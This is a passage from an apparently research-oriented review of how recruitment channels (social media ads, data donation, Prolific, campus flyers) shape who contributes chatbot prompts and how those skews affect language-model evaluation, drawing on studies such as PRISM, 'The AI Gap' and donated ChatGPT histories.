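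In Indonesia, the Facebook sample was less skewed on education than one from Dynata, a commercial survey company. It also cost less, at $1.57 per completed survey (including a small phone credit for participants) compared with $5.75 for Dynata. In the United States, Zhang, Mildenberger and colleagues recruited 2,432 people for a survey on climate change (*Quota sampling using Facebook advertisements*, 2018). Many of the results were similar to those from a randomly sampled survey panel. Separate advertisements can therefore work well, but researchers need to check the resulting samples against population figures in each country.

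### What the advertisement offers

Researchers fully control an advertisement's image and text, which also affect who takes part. In *Advertising Online Surveys on Social Media*, Neundorf and Öztürk (2025) compared 23 advertisements that recruited more than 30,000 people in Turkey and Spain. Some mentioned politics, the subject of the survey. Others offered a voucher or the chance to win a prize, and neutral ones did neither.

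In the first Turkish study, the political advertisements were the cheapest, at an average of $0.71 per participant, but only 26 percent of the people they recruited were women and 49 percent were very interested in politics. The reward advertisements cost $1.01 per participant, including the rewards, and their sample matched the population on gender (51 percent women) and political interest (14 percent very interested). However, they overrepresented people under 35, who made up half of the participants but 36 percent of the population. The neutral advertisements cost the most, at $1.53, and their samples fell between the other two on gender and political interest.

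The kind of reward also affected the cost of recruitment. Offering a one-in-seven chance of a grocery voucher brought in participants for $0.62 each, compared with $1.72 for a one-in-500 chance of an iPad, which was worth the same on average. Later tests suggested that the odds of winning made little difference, but people were less willing to respond when the advertisement did not name the shop. Neundorf and Öztürk suspect that people did not believe the offer in that case.

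An interesting topic may also attract less careful respondents. In *From Clicks to Quality*, Donzowa, Kühne and Zindel (2025) advertised a survey about climate change and immigration to Facebook users in Germany and the United States, using images that were strongly related to these topics, loosely related or neutral. In Germany, images strongly related to immigration drew 1,646 clicks, while neutral ones drew 859. But people who came through the immigration images had about 40 percent lower odds of passing an attention check, a question that tells people which answer to choose, after adjusting for gender, age, income and device. In the United States, the odds were about 30 percent lower for people who came through images strongly related to climate change.

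Results varied by measure, and people recruited through strongly themed climate images were less likely to rush through the survey in both countries. The researchers could not randomly assign users to images because Meta's system controlled who saw each one, so some of the difference may come from how the ads were delivered. Images only loosely connected to the topic did no worse than neutral ones in the final analysis, so researchers can probably hint at the subject without losing data quality.

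The same study shows that advertising without quotas can heavily skew the ages in a sample. Donzowa and colleagues paid for clicks and did not divide users into age groups. Their average participant was 60 years old in Germany and 74 in the United States, whereas campus notices tend to skew samples toward younger people.

### From survey answers to prompts

All of these studies measured how people answer questions that researchers wrote, and none asked participants to write a prompt for a language model. They are good evidence about who responds to an advertisement, but they don't directly measure what those people would ask a chatbot. An older sample might ask more about health and less about homework, but testing this would require collecting their prompts.

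The question most like a prompt in these surveys asked people to define democracy in their own words. In Neundorf and Öztürk's 2025 study, people recruited with rewards were somewhat more likely to answer it than people recruited with neutral advertisements, but their answers were shorter, with a median of five words compared with seven for people recruited with political advertisements. If the same applies to prompts, rewards would attract a broader range of writers but lead them to write less. An evaluator might accept shorter prompts, since real users write them too, but would have to be careful not to mistake the effect of rewards on length for a difference between social groups.

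### The 238 Indian prompts

A recruitment post that people pass on to their contacts starts with those who know the researcher and spreads through their friends and colleagues, who tend to have similar jobs and education. Unlike with an advertisement, researchers usually can't tell how many people saw the post, and they can't direct it to a group missing from the sample. *Using Facebook Advertising to Recruit Representative Samples* describes a Canadian study that recruited 1,048 people in 40 days with paid advertisements. The researchers believe this caused less selection bias than email lists or asking participants to recruit others, which is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing the methods directly.

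Rosenzweig and colleagues suspect that some participants in Kenya and Indonesia shared the survey link with friends because the phone credit made it worthwhile. This would explain some of the men who arrived through advertisements aimed at women, and some of the women who arrived through advertisements aimed at men.

For *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, Khona (2025) recruited people through professional networks on LinkedIn and through WhatsApp, and does not mention paid advertising. In August 2025, 40 people filled in an anonymous form that asked them to paste in their last five ChatGPT prompts without correcting them. Khona obtained 238 prompts from 39 of them. Five each would make only 195, so some people must have pasted in more than five, or the count splits some entries into several prompts.

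The advantage of this way of collecting prompts over DaKultur's is that the study's instructions could not influence the topics, because people had already written the prompts for their own purposes. One participant described a sore throat, and others asked for help with family decisions. People could still leave out anything embarrassing, even though the form was anonymous.

The 40 participants were a narrow group. Thirty-one were aged 35 or under, and none was over 55. Twenty-two came from Mumbai, Bangalore or Delhi, which have a far smaller share of India's population. Every prompt was in English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The form had no questions about gender or education, so any skew in either is unknown.

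Khona acknowledges that the findings apply to English-speaking urban professionals and that the sample probably leaves out rural users, low-income users and users of other languages. The figures are imprecise even for that group. Work was the main use for 17 of the 40 participants (42.5 percent). If they had been a random sample of such professionals, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 27 to 58 percent. With about six prompts per person and the within-person correlation of 0.2 assumed for DaKultur, the 238 prompts would carry about as much information as 118 independent ones.

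Khona contrasts the 85 percent of the study's participants who used ChatGPT daily with the 28 percent of employed Americans who use it for work. But the participants had answered a request for ChatGPT prompts, while the American figure is a share of all employed Americans, including those who have never used it. The difference therefore can't show that Indians have adopted the technology more fully.

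Khona's prompts averaged about 1,080 characters, compared with 296 in WildChat. Professionals may paste in emails and reports from work, while visitors to a free public website ask for other things. A few very long prompts could also account for much of the average. If the difference comes from recruitment, it could matter to evaluators, because a model that handles short questions well may still handle long documents poorly.

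Evaluators can therefore use the collection to find kinds of prompts that a test for India should include, such as questions with amounts in lakhs and crores (hundreds of thousands and tens of millions), but not to estimate how common these prompts are among Indian users.

### Separate campaigns for Tamazight

In *TutlAit v1*, Chadi, Ait El Arbi and colleagues (2026) collected speech in Tamazight, an official language of Morocco alongside Arabic. Tamazight has three main regional varieties in the country, from the Souss, the Middle Atlas and the Rif. To reach several communities, the researchers ran a separate campaign for each on LinkedIn and Instagram, with material adapted to that community. They do not say whether they paid for advertising.

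Volunteers created an account and gave their Tamazight variety, age and region. They then either read a sentence in Arabic and recorded a Tamazight translation, or listened to Tamazight and typed an Arabic translation. The dataset is a resource for speech recognition, not a collection of prompts, but it is useful here because the 2024 census counted the speakers of each variety, so the volunteers recruited by the campaigns can be compared with the population. The census figures in the table are shares of all speakers of the three varieties.

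| Variety | Share of speakers | Share of recordings | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souss | 57.3% | 25.2% | −32.0 |
| Middle Atlas | 29.8% | 74.4% | +44.6 |
| Rif | 12.9% | 0.2% | −12.7 |

The Rif has about one in eight of the speakers, but only 22 of the 13,384 recordings came from there. The imbalance between the other two varieties is slightly smaller by duration than by number of recordings, because recordings from the Souss are longer on average. Souss recordings make up about a third of the 20.9 hours.

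These differences reflect more than the success of the campaigns. Some of the recordings are short segments that the team cut from films, television series and other media, mostly on YouTube. One volunteer can also make hundreds of recordings, so a variety's share of recordings may be very different from its share of volunteers. The dataset's index labels each file by source and gives each speaker an anonymous identifier, so other researchers can separate the volunteers from the media and count the volunteers.

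Registration and the tasks probably excluded some speakers whom the campaigns reached. Volunteers needed an email address and had to read or write Arabic, and the website was available in French, Arabic and English but not in Tamazight. An older villager who speaks Tamazight every day but never learned to read could not have contributed alone.

The team supplied the sentences and media excerpts, so self-selection affected the voices, accents and choice of words more than the topics. Evaluators could use these recordings to judge to some extent how well a system understands speakers from the Middle Atlas and the Souss, but hardly at all for speakers from the Rif. The 22 Rif recordings last about three minutes in total, and an evaluator would have to count each one almost 80 times to give that variety its proper weight.

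With a quota for each variety, the team would have seen the shortage while they could still act on it. Rosenzweig and colleagues recommend checking who is being recruited during the campaign, then spending more on the missing groups, changing the advertisements aimed at them or running those advertisements for longer. Chadi and colleagues are still adding recordings and name the Rif as a priority.

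## Donated ChatGPT histories

Khona's participants pasted in a few recent prompts and could skip any that embarrassed them. In data donation, a person instead exports the record of their past conversations with a chatbot and gives it to researchers. According to ODISSEI, a Dutch research infrastructure for the social sciences, a ChatGPT user requests the data from OpenAI, usually receives it by email within minutes, and passes it on. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their data.

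As in Khona's study, nobody has to invent a test question. But donors have to decide whether to hand over months or years of private conversations, and someone who would happily write three questions about Danish food might well refuse.

### Four countries through Clickworker

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, two researchers recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they uploaded their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022. The users also stated their age and gender. The researchers paid each person at least the local minimum wage for the time the task was expected to take.

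| Country | Participants | Conversations | Men | Aged 36 or over | Median conversations per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | 77% | 15% | 51 |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | 53% | 22% | 91 |
| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | 45% | 37% | 62 |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | 76% | 16% | 55 |

The surplus of men in the Indian sample probably has only a small effect on the results. Coursework made up 26 percent of Indian women's conversations and 18 percent of men's, the only gender difference in purpose that remained significant after statistical correction. Multiplying that 8-point gap by a skew of about 27 points gives an error of roughly 2 points in the share of coursework. Topics showed no reliable gender differences under OpenAI's standard categories. When software instead grouped each country's conversations into topics of its own, the only reliable difference was that Brazilian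 men asked more about programming than Brazilian women did.

Occupation is a more serious problem. Clickworker participants do paid online tasks and many are students, so the researchers expect the sample to contain too few salaried office workers. Work accounted for 18.5 percent of the Indian conversations, compared with 27 percent in OpenAI's worldwide figures. Earning money online was among the five largest topics in India and Pakistan, which is unsurprising given that participants were recruited on a website that pays for online tasks. The researchers collected no data on occupation or education, so nobody can reweight the sample by either.

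This collection also excludes people who have no ChatGPT history to donate, such as those who use AI only inside WhatsApp or a search engine, or only through Gemini, Google's chatbot. For the developer of a WhatsApp assistant, it is therefore evidence about another product's users.

The number of conversations also overstates the collection's precision. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, as assumed for DaKultur, the 202,590 conversations carry about as much information as 6,100 independent ones. More conversations from the same 1,252 people could not raise that figure above 6,260. Uneven contributions lower it further, since a quarter of participants contributed 15 conversations or fewer and another quarter contributed 193 or more.

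### European access rights and campus flyers

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people who used their GDPR right of access. Although the GDPR is a European law, 149 of them lived in the United States, and the rest lived in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The researchers recruited them on Prolific and paid them $5 for the conversations, plus small amounts for a survey and other files. Sixty-one percent were men, and only four people were 65 or older.

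Karnam and colleagues wanted to study how use changes over time, so they required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This rule excludes many ordinary users. More than half of the donors in the four-country collection would have failed it, since their median was 60 conversations. The 300 participants were also keen on AI. Thirty percent paid for a subscription, and 60 percent preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information.

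Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 WildChat users who met the same requirements. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns and the WildChat conversations 2.6. The researchers argue that people behave differently when they know in advance that others will read what they type, as WildChat's users did. That may explain part of the gap, but the comparison used the later WildChat release, which contains many near-identical prompts, and a person who ran one translation template hundreds of times would qualify as a heavy user.

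For a much smaller collection, described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) put up flyers headed "Do You Use ChatGPT?" at bus stops, libraries, student centres and cafeterias at a university in the northeastern United States. Thirty-six undergraduates donated 1,631 conversations from December 2022 to January 2024. Each received $10, plus $2 for each friend they referred, up to a maximum of five. The sample may therefore include groups of friends.

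The researchers recorded no age, gender or degree subject, to protect the students' privacy. They expect a modest surplus of science and engineering students, partly because one of the cafeterias was the engineering dining hall, but they can't check. The 36 students could also be almost all men or almost all women. The caution is understandable, since a few personal details could identify someone in so small a group. An anonymous questionnaire, stored separately from the histories, could still have given totals for the whole group.

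The study accepted only people whose main language was English, so the sample is certainly skewed by language. A test built from these histories would contain few prompts from international students who write in a second language or switch between languages.

### Who agrees to donate

Researchers can rarely compare donors with people who refuse, because they have no data from them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found a partial way around this in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, a study of how often people on Prolific use ChatGPT to answer paid studies. In an earlier project, 767 Prolific participants from the United States, Britain and Canada had donated their ChatGPT histories. In July and August 2026, the researchers invited the same people to upload their Prolific work history too, and 425 did.

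The researchers could then look up both groups' ChatGPT use. The median was 0.252 conversations a day among the 425 people who donated again and 0.259 among the 342 who did not, or about one every four days in each group. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were small, and none was statistically significant after correction.

This is reassuring about the second donation. People who relied on ChatGPT for paid studies had a reason not to donate their histories. If they were also the heaviest users, the 425 should have used ChatGPT noticeably less than the others, but they did not. However, the comparison covers only how much people used ChatGPT, not what they asked it.

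Comparing the 425 with the 342 provides little evidence about people who refuse the first donation, because all 767 had already agreed to share their private conversations. If everyone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness had refused the first request, they would be missing from both groups, and the groups could still match perfectly.

Far more people dropped out at the first request than at the second. Of the 2,884 people who met the requirements for the earlier project, 767 (27 percent) finished it and donated. The others may have objected to sharing their chats or found the export a nuisance. Sehgal and colleagues report no comparison between the donors and non-donors. If a model scored 60 percent on the donors' prompts, its score on prompts from all 2,884 people could in principle be anywhere from 16 to 89 percent.

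In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a website for talking to invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chats. The survey offers some evidence about first donations because donors can be compared with people who kept their chats private. Donors had used the site for longer, were more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots and reported lower well-being. Single people had about 50 percent higher odds of donating, after adjustment for the other traits. Intensive users had lower odds in the regression results, although a sentence in the paper states the opposite.

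These results suggest that donated histories could contain too many intimate conversations, rather than too few as one might expect, at least on a site of this kind. The people most willing to confide in a chatbot were also the most willing to share the record with researchers. The survey can't show how its respondents differ from people who ignored it.

Even a large excess of donors with depressive symptoms might barely change the overall mix of prompts. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 195 of 766 donors had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Mental health was the topic of 5.7 percent of their conversations and 3.1 percent of the other donors'. If only 10 percent of all users had such symptoms, instead of the 25 percent found among donors, the average share of conversations about mental health would fall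 from about 3.8 to 3.4 percent. The skew would matter much more to an evaluator estimating how many users turn to a chatbot when distressed.

Willingness to donate also depends on what researchers request. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026), 205 people in Switzerland asked a test chatbot about upcoming ballots. The researchers then asked to keep the conversations for training an open AI model, and 91.7 percent of participants agreed. They were sharing a few questions they had just typed for the study, and they had no file to export.

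The effort of donating probably also affects who takes part. *Beyond Red Teaming*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, draws on more than a decade of collecting social media data. People were more willing to give a Twitter handle than to install software or download their viewing history, and the easier methods produced better samples. A one-click way to donate might therefore reduce the skew more than a larger payment would, though nobody seems to have compared the two for chatbot histories.

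### What donated prompts would add

Donated histories include whole conversations. Most compar:IA votes came after a single prompt, so the site provides little evidence of how a model responds to a fifth or sixth message. Donors' conversations also cover subjects that people avoid when they write for a study, such as the difficult social situations that were rare in DaKultur.

In the four-country project, software labelled conversations as expressive if the user was sharing feelings or reflections. One of the project's researchers read 100 of these conversations from each country and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. An Indian user described a long-distance relationship and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who stopped replying, and asked what to do. Evaluations that test emotional support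 and practical advice with separate prompts would not cover this combination.

Evaluators could also use the histories to correct a test's mix of languages. In India, 89 percent of the conversations in which donors gave ChatGPT a task were in English, compared with 69 percent of the expressive ones. Most of this difference came from differences in topic, since people discussing the same topic used English about equally often in both kinds. A test made up of English office tasks would still leave out much of what these donors wrote.

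Some real messages don't ask for anything. *RealCompanion* (2026) is a benchmark built from the histories of ten people who used an AI companion app. Their conversations contain greetings, running jokes and long stretches without a question, and the companion sent the first message on 217 of the 430 active days. Test writers seldom invent messages like these, because it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

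Old conversations are awkward to reuse because a user's second message responds to what the old model said and may make no sense after a new model's answer. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the new model the conversation up to a certain point and judging only its next reply. Donors could serve as judges, since they know best what they wanted. When they donate, researchers could ask them to rate new answers to a few of their old prompts.

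### What privacy filtering may remove

In the four-country project, a script in the participant's browser deleted names, email addresses and other direct identifiers before upload. It could not remove every revealing detail, such as a description of a workplace or a family event. The researchers therefore keep the text private and publish only labels for each conversation, including its topic, language and month, and the donor's age, gender and country. Academics can apply for access to part of the text but may not redistribute it or use it commercially.

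Evaluators can use the public labels to check whether their own prompts have a realistic mix of topics. But they can't publish a benchmark made from the conversations, and a company can't use the conversations even in private.

Stricter filtering can damage the prompts. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny et al., 2026) collected histories from 82 American adults, recruited through social media and rewarded with a humorous report on their year of chatbot use. Software replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. A request for a birthday message still makes sense after this change, but a question about N.F.S. Grundtvig or the island of Lolland loses its subject, so the same filter would ruin much of a dataset like DaKultur. Substituting another real name might keep a question about restaurants usable, but it would change the right answer to a question about history.

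Participants in that study could also delete any part of their history before the analysis. Some still worried that others would judge them, although the researchers kept no raw conversations. These deletions leave no trace in the data, and participants probably delete conversations about embarrassing subjects most often. Researchers could at least have the software on the donor's computer count the deleted conversations.

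The simplest precaution is to discard every conversation that contains personal data. compar:IA does this before publication and loses about 5 percent of its conversations. The loss would be far larger for donated histories. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35 percent of their conversations, using a broad definition that includes personal views and feelings. The most common kinds concerned locations, family and friends, and health. If judges approved 60 percent of a model's answers in conversations with personal data and 80 percent in the rest, the model's true acceptance rate would be 73 percent, but the filtered test would show 80 percent.

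## PRISM and a study of social class: who writes which prompts

Uneven participation changes a test's prompts only if the missing people would have asked for different things. In DaKultur, women asked more about food and men more about politics, but that study had only 63 participants. Two larger projects recorded who wrote each of several thousand prompts. PRISM has detailed results on age, gender and region, and "The AI Gap" compares social classes.

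### How PRISM links prompts to people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people to take part in a study of 21 language models in November and December 2023. The models are long out of date, but few datasets contain as much information about the people who wrote the prompts.

PRISM recruited participants through Prolific, required them to be fluent in English and paid them £9 an hour. 1,500 people answered a survey about their age, gender, education, work, ethnicity, religion and country, and 1,396 of them then talked to the models. PRISM asked each for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the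 model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

Prolific matched the UK and US samples to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, but the match was imperfect, partly because Prolific gives places that fill slowly, such as those for people over 65, to other groups. The researchers later dropped some participants to bring the samples closer to the census, leaving 243 people in the British sample and 230 in the American one. Some combinations of age, gender and ethnicity were still about 7 percentage points off. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American one had too many White people.

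Elsewhere, the researchers set limits for each country so that none would dominate, but they could recruit only people who had signed up to Prolific. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94 percent of the participants born in the Middle East came from Israel.

### Topics by gender, age and region

Kirk and colleagues used software to group opening prompts with similar meanings. It found 22 topics, and about a third of the prompts fitted none of them. For each topic, they estimated how much gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion each changed the chance that someone would raise it, holding the other traits and the type of conversation constant.

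Of 638 such estimates, 73 were statistically significant at the 1 percent level, compared with about six expected if these traits made no difference. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity than men did. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than 18- to 24-year-olds did, and less about relationships and finding a job. Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants did. Americans asked more about abortion than people from almost every other region.

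These differences are real but explain little of what any one person asks. On a scale from 0 (no help in predicting the topic) to 1, their predictive value averaged 0.03 across the 22 topics, about as low as the values Enock and Margetts found for British adults' uses of chatbots. Part of this small effect comes from the researchers' instructions. The best-predicted topic was relationships, at 0.11, and 602 of its 816 prompts came from conversations in which participants had to discuss their values.

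Kirk and colleagues' published counts show the size of the gender difference more clearly. The table gives each topic's share of the 2,657 prompts from women and the 2,689 from men that fitted a topic, without adjusting for other traits.

| Topic | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Recipes and cooking | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Elections and parties | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | 6.3% | 3.9% |
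| Sport, music and television | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Israel and Palestine | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Planning celebrations | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| AI and machine learning | 1.4% | 3.3% |

Across all 22 topics, the dissimilarity index between women's and men's prompts is 15 points. Chance alone would produce an index of about 5 points in samples of this size.

Suppose men write 90 percent of a test's prompts but make up half of its target population. The test's topic mix would then be off by 0.4 × 15, or 6 points. If a model's acceptance rates on the 22 topics all lie within 20 points of each other, this error changes its overall score by at most 1.2 points. Most evaluators could accept that, although the calculation ignores any difference between men's and women's prompts on the same topic.

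Region matters more for some subjects. Abortion made up 5.4 percent of the prompts from people born in the US and 1.3 percent of those from people born in the UK. For immigration, the figures were 0.8 and 4.4 percent. Among participants born in the Middle East, 24 percent of prompts were about Israel and Palestine, compared with 5 percent among everyone else. The study took place a few weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, so this gap would probably have been smaller a year earlier.

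### Shared questions and local ones

Chileans and Canadians may both ask about elections, but about different ones, so a shared topic can hide large differences. Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked for groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. Allowing for chance, 84 percent of these groups were at least as mixed in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region as expected from random selection. In one group, 14 people asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not. The researchers conclude that people from different backgrounds occupy "common discussion spaces".

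That conclusion covers only 13 percent of the prompts, roughly 1,030 in 273 groups that averaged fewer than four prompts each. A high percentage was also likely from the start, because it is very hard to show that a group of two or three people is less mixed than chance would make it. The largest groups consisted of greetings such as "Hello". The remaining 87 percent of prompts had no near match from another participant, which suggests that much of the variation is between individuals.

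The exceptions are more informative for an evaluator. White Americans asked most of the questions about gun laws, and White participants in Britain asked most of those about Scottish independence and Brexit. Australians and New Zealanders asked about treaties on indigenous rights, and Latin Americans about politics in Mexico, Argentina and Chile. A test written without New Zealanders would probably omit the Treaty of Waitangi, the agreement on which Māori rights are based.

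### Changing whose ratings count

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a skewed group chooses a model for everyone. They drew 100 people at random from the American sample, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample had rated it. They repeated this many times, then did the same with 100 men, 100 White people, 100 people aged 45 or over, and mixed groups of 10, 20 and 50.

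Compared with mixed groups of 100, groups of men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well. Groups of White people tended to choose models that suited the sample slightly better on average but non-White participants worse, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-White panel. Small mixed groups also picked poor models more often than large ones did, so even a perfectly balanced panel of ten would not solve the problem.

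No single model would have pleased everyone in the American sample. The most popular one won 45 percent of the time when participants saw its answer alongside others, usually three. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, but participants still preferred another answer more than half the time.

Participants rated answers to their own prompts, so this experiment does not isolate their tastes. In 40 cases, however, two or more people happened to type the same prompt and received exactly the same answer. Their highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 35 points out of 100, compared with 6 points when one person rated the same answer more than once. So people can disagree strongly about an answer even when the prompt is identical. But many of these prompts were greetings, and because the comparison is between individuals, it can't show that men and women or young and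 old people disagree.

Differences in model rankings between regions are weaker evidence. A small Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia. But only 60 participants were born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even a sample of 100 randomly chosen people could barely distinguish the ten best models. HUMAINE, where rankings differed by age, provides better evidence that rankings vary between groups of people.

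A later experiment suggests that people's tastes overlap a good deal. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back after two years, and 530 of them compared four versions of a model without knowing which was which. A version trained on each person's own earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's combined ratings. The overlap may be smaller than this result suggests, because about six conversations per person may be too few for a model to learn what makes someone's taste unusual.

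### Can anyone tell who wrote a prompt?

If two groups wrote very different prompts, a reader should be able to guess a writer's group from a conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a large language model, guess participants' traits from about 7,500 PRISM conversations. It did better than always naming the largest group on only two traits, gender (59 percent correct against 50) and English proficiency (70 against 59). It chose the right one of three education levels 33 percent of the time, the same as random guessing.

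The test may understate the differences between graduates and non-graduates. In about 60 percent of PRISM conversations, participants had to discuss values or controversies, and the two groups may differ more in what they ask in everyday use. Kimi also received only one conversation at a time, and a person's whole history would contain more clues. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that graduates write a recognisably different kind of prompt.

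*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) placed PRISM conversations before questions about matters such as pay and found that models' answers varied with the participant's background. For example, models suggested lower salaries after conversations with non-White participants. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models and measured how large the differences were. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000.

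The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the person's traits did. For example, a model might recommend a different salary after a conversation about job searches than after one about holiday plans. Because some groups raise certain topics more often, topic is partly a proxy for group. This is a reason to check a test's mix of topics even when its mix of participants looks acceptable.

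### Social class in "The AI Gap"

PRISM participants wrote their prompts for the study, whereas *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) asked for prompts that people had already used. The researchers asked 1,000 native English speakers on Prolific, mainly Americans and Britons, for their last ten questions or requests to a chatbot. Participants could copy these from their chat history and received a bonus for each extra prompt. The bonus gave them a reason to share more prompts, but also to invent some. The researchers collected 6,482 prompts in total.

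They measured class with the MacArthur scale, a picture of a ten-rung ladder on which people mark where they stand in society. Participants in this survey marked where they stood "in terms of wealth". The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class. Most people in the first large round chose the middle, so the researchers recruited another 380 people from the two ends. The sample therefore allows comparisons between classes but does not show how large each class is.

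This kind of ladder measures how people see themselves. As Bassignana and colleagues note, most people compare themselves with their peers and conclude they are somewhere in the middle. A teacher with wealthy friends and a cleaner who owns a house might mark the same rung.

Participants from higher social classes used chatbots more often. Middle- and upper-class participants were more likely to use them for work, education, writing, coding and data analysis. Lower-class participants were more likely to use them for entertainment, general knowledge, brainstorming and conversation.

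Bassignana and colleagues describe these as strong associations because the differences are highly significant. Statistical significance means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. Cramér's V, a common measure of the strength of an association, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Calculated from the published test results, it is 0.18 between class and frequency of use, and about 0.1 between class and either the context or the task. Knowing someone's class would help only a little in guessing what they use a chatbot for.

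The prompts themselves also differed.

| Measure | Lower | Middle | Upper | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Lower against upper |
| Concreteness of words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Upper against the others |
| Prompts with a greeting, "please" or "thanks" | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% | No |

Lower-class prompts were almost 50% longer on average than upper-class ones. The researchers suggest that upper-class participants have larger vocabularies and need fewer words, but they found no significant difference in vocabulary. A few people who pasted in long documents could also have skewed the average. The prompts differed in concreteness by only 0.09 on a scale that spans four points. According to the abstract, lower-class users treat chatbots more like people, for example by greeting them, but the difference was not significant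 in the paper's own test.

None of these comparisons adjusts for age, gender or country. If upper-class participants were older, or more often American, those differences could explain some of the apparent effect of class.

All three classes asked for translations, medical advice, and help with mental health and writing. Groups of prompts about travel, inclusivity and good communication stood out only among upper-class participants. Bassignana and colleagues give examples of these topics but no counts, so some of the topics could come from a few people who each wrote several similar prompts. The software also identifies a topic only where it finds enough similar prompts, so lower-class participants may have asked about travel too, but less often.

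The clearest differences were between prompts on the same topic. On money, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt and whether they had to join a credit union to get a loan, while upper-class participants asked when to buy a house and how long to invest for. On work, lower-class participants asked for a covering letter for a restaurant job, while upper-class participants asked for strategies for leading a team.

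To test whether the classes' prompts were "easily distinguishable", the researchers trained a simple program to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt. It scored 39 out of 100 on a measure that weights each class equally. Always guessing the largest class would score 25, and guessing at random in proportion to each class's size would score about 33. The prompts therefore contain some trace of class, and a better program might find more, but most of them could have come from a writer of any class.

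### From different prompts to missing ones

Even if two groups differ on average, a sample of prompts from one can contain nearly everything the other would ask. Suppose 2 percent of lower-class prompts and 0.5 percent of upper-class prompts are about reducing debt. A test with 1,000 independent prompts from upper-class writers would contain about five on debt. The chance of it containing none is less than 1 percent, so the test would almost certainly cover the subject, if a single prompt counts as coverage.

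Five prompts, however, are too few to measure the model's acceptance rate on debt questions reliably. If the true rate is 60 percent, the standard error is 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 96 debt prompts, which would require collecting about 19,000 prompts from upper-class writers or 4,800 from lower-class ones. A large enough skewed sample would work here, but it is an inefficient way to cover the subject.

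Collecting more prompts from a group can't fill a gap if that group never writes the missing kind of prompt. For example, upper-class participants' questions about debt might all concern mortgages and never mention credit unions. A table of topics would show debt as covered, even though the test contained nothing that a person with an overdue electricity bill would ask. PRISM's questions about the Treaty of Waitangi are a similar case, but involve differences by country rather than class.

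Evaluators could try to fill such gaps by having a language model imitate the missing people. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imitate each participant based on their survey answers and earlier conversations. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones did. But they raised different topics and were much more alike than the people they imitated, so they would be a poor source of unusual prompts.

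### Do models serve some classes worse?

Bassignana and colleagues measured how people of different classes use chatbots and what they type. They did not compare the quality of a model's answers to these prompts, so their warning that models may be less effective for lower-class users, who might then stop using them, is an inference.

Higher-class users may be over-represented in the data that models learn from, so models might handle the longer, more concrete requests of lower-class users less well. Upper-class participants also favoured tasks such as summarising and mathematics, which are easy to score against a correct answer. Brainstorming and conversation, which lower-class users do most, need human judges, so developers who rely on automatic tests could overlook a weakness in these tasks.

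The second part is more convincing, because it requires only that developers improve what they measure. The first is doubtful, because a longer prompt often gives a model more information, and a difference of 0.09 in average concreteness seems unlikely to cause errors.

Other studies give mixed evidence. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models gave less factual answers after reading a short biography of a user with little education or poor English. In their own tests with real conversations, education was among the traits that affected advice least. A biography states a person's education outright, which real users seldom do. But Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the same questions after every conversation, so their result can't show how well models answer the questions less educated people would choose to ask.

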